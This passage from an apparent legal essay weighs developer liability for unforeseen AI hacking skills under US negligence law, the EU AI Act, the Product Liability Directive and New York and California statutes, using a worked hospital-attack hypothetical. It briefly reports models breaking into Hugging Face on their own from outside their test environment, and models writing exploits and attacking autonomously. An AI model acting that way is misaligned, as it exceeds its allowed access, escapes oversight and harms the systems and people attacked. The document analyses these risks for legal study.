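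A court should still judge the developer by the information available at the time. An obscure result about a tiny model would not put anyone on notice, and an explanation that seems obvious after an attack may have been one of many possibilities before it. However, a developer may have to act on what it learns after release. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, it can do little more than warn people, so it has more reason to test thoroughly before release.

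### The EU's AI Act

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from an AI system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Banning hacking in the terms of use would therefore not make it unforeseeable. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets the Act as requiring providers to anticipate such misuse and take measures that reflect the state of the art.

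However, this phrase matters mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. According to the summary of Article 9 in INNOQ's *Article Browser*, providers of these systems must deal with known and foreseeable risks throughout the systems' lives. A general coding model does not normally count as high-risk. The duties are also not yet in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July postponed them for many systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

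The rules for general-purpose models are more relevant and depend on two other definitions. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, whether or not the developer trained for them. "Systemic risk" is a risk specific to such capabilities that could spread widely and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public safety. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions offensive cyber capabilities, including the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Developers have therefore had official notice since 2024 that this kind of skill may appear.

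*Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, that gives

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$$

or about 3% of the threshold. Computation is only a rough guide to skill, but developers know in advance how much they will use. *Recital 112* points out that training takes considerable planning, and says a provider should notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Skills are different. *Recital 111* acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release.

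Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to produce dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. They can show compliance by following a code of practice or by other means.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, deals separately with the kind, level and timing of dangerous skills. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), developers who sign the code must always assess four risks, including cyber offence, so they do not have to predict the most worrying kinds themselves. To find other risks, they consult sources such as published research, forecasts and the capabilities of rival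 models. They then measure the level through tests, some of which must be open-ended and look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". They must also estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, which is sensible given how poor such forecasts are.

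The Code is voluntary, and its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to the chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It could still influence negligence cases elsewhere, since a claimant could offer it as evidence of what a careful developer does. The developer could reasonably reply that an ordinary careful company does not always do everything the strictest guidance recommends, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code's minimum standard goes far beyond current industry practice.

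The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter objecting that the most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves. That is a serious weakness when outsiders cannot see the training data or repeat the tests.

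### Liability for defective products

The AI Act mainly protects people by regulating developers, and its fines do not compensate anyone. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, injured people can claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. DataGuidance notes that developers of software, including AI systems, count as manufacturers. The Council of the EU (2024) acknowledged in the new directive's text that the 1985 directive it replaces had left the meaning of "product" uncertain.

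According to A&O Shearman, whether a product is defective depends on the safety that the public can reasonably expect, and one relevant factor is the product's ability to learn or acquire new functions after deployment. This clearly covers a system that keeps training on its users' data. It fits less well when the parameters have not changed and a user discovers an existing skill, as happened with GPT-3's reasoning. An injured person could then argue that the model was already unsafe when it was released. It is also debatable whether a coding model is defective because it can hack, since a sharp knife is not defective because it can hurt somebody. The argument for a defect is stronger if the developer left out safeguards that the public could expect.

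Under what is often called the development-risk defence, a developer is not liable for a defect if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it when the product went on the market or while it was within the manufacturer's control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, which may be well beyond what the developer knew. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* adds that member states can exclude the defence, which Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) allows under certain conditions.

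The defence is narrower than it sounds for untargeted skills, because a skill that scientists could not predict before training may still be easy to find in the finished model. If a standard hacking test would have revealed the skill, the developer can hardly claim that nobody could have discovered it. The defence is more plausible if the skill appears only with a prompting method that someone invents years later.

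The directive mostly protects individuals. A company cannot use it to recover the cost of a break-in, and damage to data is not covered if the data was exclusively for professional use. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). IBF Solutions' *The new EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law.

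### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report their assessments when they release new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a human criminal break into one hospital would probably fall outside the definition, although the same skill could support a much larger attack.

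New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) will impose similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but thought its obligations too broad and vague, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version, which is closer to California's law, in March 2026. It covers models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ calculations, as IRMI explains, and places the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its requirements include disclosures, published risk documents and incident reports, according to Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A new state office will be able to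 add detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both laws mainly require disclosure, so a developer can comply and still be negligent. But these disclosures could become important evidence. If a company's published framework lists hacking as a risk of its models, the company will have trouble arguing later that it did not expect the skill.

This was the position in early December 2026:

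| Rules | Status |
|---|---|
| Negligence in US states | In force, with differences between states |
| EU duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU duties for many high-risk systems | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | In force |
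| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The federal government also opposes the state laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Such an order does not by itself repeal a state law.

### Does unpredictability excuse the developer?

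Matthew Scherer made the best-known case for doubt in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). He argued that AI systems can reach solutions people would not consider, and that a system that keeps learning after it leaves its designers may behave as it does partly because of experiences they could not control. A court might then treat that learning as a superseding cause, an intervening event so unexpected that it ends the responsibility of whoever acted first. Scherer worried that this could leave victims without compensation. He proposed a certification system in which makers of certified AI would have limited liability, while makers of uncertified AI would be strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault.

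The argument is strongest when the harm is of a new kind. Before 2025, a developer that fine-tuned a model on insecure code had no good reason to expect the model to tell users to kill their husbands. Holding a company responsible for failing to prevent something that experts would have thought unlikely looks more like punishing bad luck than carelessness.

Other lawyers reply that unpredictability is itself a known danger. A company that releases a model knowing that such models often have undiscovered skills has chosen to take that risk, and it can respond by testing widely, releasing the model in stages and watching how people use it. The Code of Practice takes this approach by requiring open-ended tests. However, this argument can easily be taken too far.

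If knowing that a model might do something unexpected counted as foreseeing every harm it causes, negligence would in effect become strict liability. A claimant should have to identify a precaution that the developer skipped and show that it would probably have prevented the kind of harm that occurred.

Gabriel Weil criticises that requirement in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that victims will often be unable to name a precaution because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. He favours strict liability for harms from dangerous AI, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages that reflect the risk of disasters too large for any company to pay for. Developers would then have a reason to look for untargeted skills even where no court could say exactly which test they should have run. They would also have to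 consider whether to release a model at all, whereas negligence law concentrates on how carefully they release it.

The main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for harms they could not reasonably have prevented, while most of the benefits of a useful model go to other people. They might then withhold models that help defenders as much as attackers. Foreseeability would also still matter. Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, only if it is uncommon and creates a "foreseeable and highly significant" risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

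### One coding model, released in 2021 or late 2026

Suppose a company trains a model to write programs, without including any security tasks in the training, and releases it to the public. The model turns out to be good at hacking. A criminal uses it to write an exploit and shut down a hospital's network, and a patient is injured by the delay in treatment. The patient sues the developer for negligence.

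In 2021, even OpenAI's Codex models failed most of a set of short Python problems on the first attempt. OpenAI had publicly discussed the risk of malware but judged that Codex did not make it materially easier to write. The general kind of harm was therefore foreseeable, but a careful developer had little reason to expect a model that could break into a hospital. Suppose the developer would have estimated that a $50,000 security test had a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a $10 million loss. The test's expected benefit would be only $100. If the developer had tried some obvious requests for malware and found nothing alarming, the patient would probably lose the lawsuit.

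An employee having seen the model write a working exploit before release could reverse that result. The company would then have actual knowledge, and the lack of published evidence would no longer help it.

By late 2026, published evidence has changed the answer even for a company that knows nothing about its own model's hacking skill. Anthropic has said that such skill came from general improvements, Claude Opus 5 wrote exploits without deliberate security training, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its skill after Moonshot removed the security data. In June, the European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, formally warned that frontier models can discover vulnerabilities, write exploits and carry out whole attacks by themselves. If a careful developer would now see a 1% chance that the test prevents the loss, the test's expected benefit is $100,000,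 twice its cost. The company could not excuse failing to test by saying it had trained the model only to program.

The company could still win if it had taken reasonable care. A model's failure to show a skill in testing is weak evidence that it lacks the skill, but a company that tested with good tools and many attempts, blocked requests for exploits and monitored suspicious accounts may have done all that the law requires. The patient would have to identify another precaution that a careful developer would have taken.

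The patient must also prove factual causation, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. This may be harder in 2026 than in 2021, because the criminal has more alternatives. Suppose such an attack succeeds 40% of the time with the model. In 2021, the same criminal without it might succeed 10% of the time. Among successful attacks, the share that depended on the model is

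$$\frac{0.40 - 0.10}{0.40} = 75\%$$

which is above the usual standard of more likely than not. In 2026, a criminal who could not use this model might download another and succeed 35% of the time. The share falls to 12.5%, and the patient would probably lose on this point. These figures are invented, but they show how the spread of capable models can make a harm more foreseeable and at the same time make it harder to blame on one developer. Records showing that the model supplied an exploit no rival could have written would help the patient considerably.

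A crime committed by someone else can also be foreseeable. Under the older *Restatement (Second)*, reproduced in Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020), conduct can be negligent because of what another person will foreseeably do. The Colorado Court of Appeals' *Garcia v. Colo. Cab Co* (2021) concerned a passenger who assaulted a taxi driver, then attacked a man who came to help and ran him over with the cab. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) summarised the lower court's view that even a deliberate crime does not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the scope of the foreseeable risks. Criminal hacking fits that description well in 2026, since it is the main reason to test a model for exploit writing.

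Courts are nevertheless reluctant to hold companies liable for crimes committed by strangers. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained guns a duty of care in how they marketed and distributed handguns, although such shootings were plainly foreseeable. A developer would rely on this case. The patient could answer that a company running a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a user, which a gun maker cannot do after a sale. That argument would not work against a developer that had published the model's weights.

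Sometimes no criminal is involved. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, from outside their test environment. In such a case, the developer could only point to the model's own behaviour as the intervening cause, as in Scherer's argument. That argument might have persuaded a court in 2021, but it would be much less convincing after a well-publicised incident of the same kind.

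In the EU, the 2021 developer had no AI Act to comply with. In late 2026, a developer whose model has systemic risk must assess the model's hacking skill before any attack occurs, and the Commission can act before anyone is harmed. The patient's claim for compensation would depend partly on the release date, because the new Product Liability Directive would cover a model released on 12 December 2026 but would not normally cover one released a week earlier. If a defect in the model had also caused the injury, the attacker's crime would not reduce the developer's liability to the patient.

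The development-risk defence would be hard to use in 2026, when many organisations know how to test for hacking. Even in 2021, under the similar defence in the old directive, the developer would have had to explain why nobody could have discovered the skill by giving the finished model a few hacking exercises. A developer that was careful by the standards of its time could therefore defeat a negligence claim but still fail to establish this defence.
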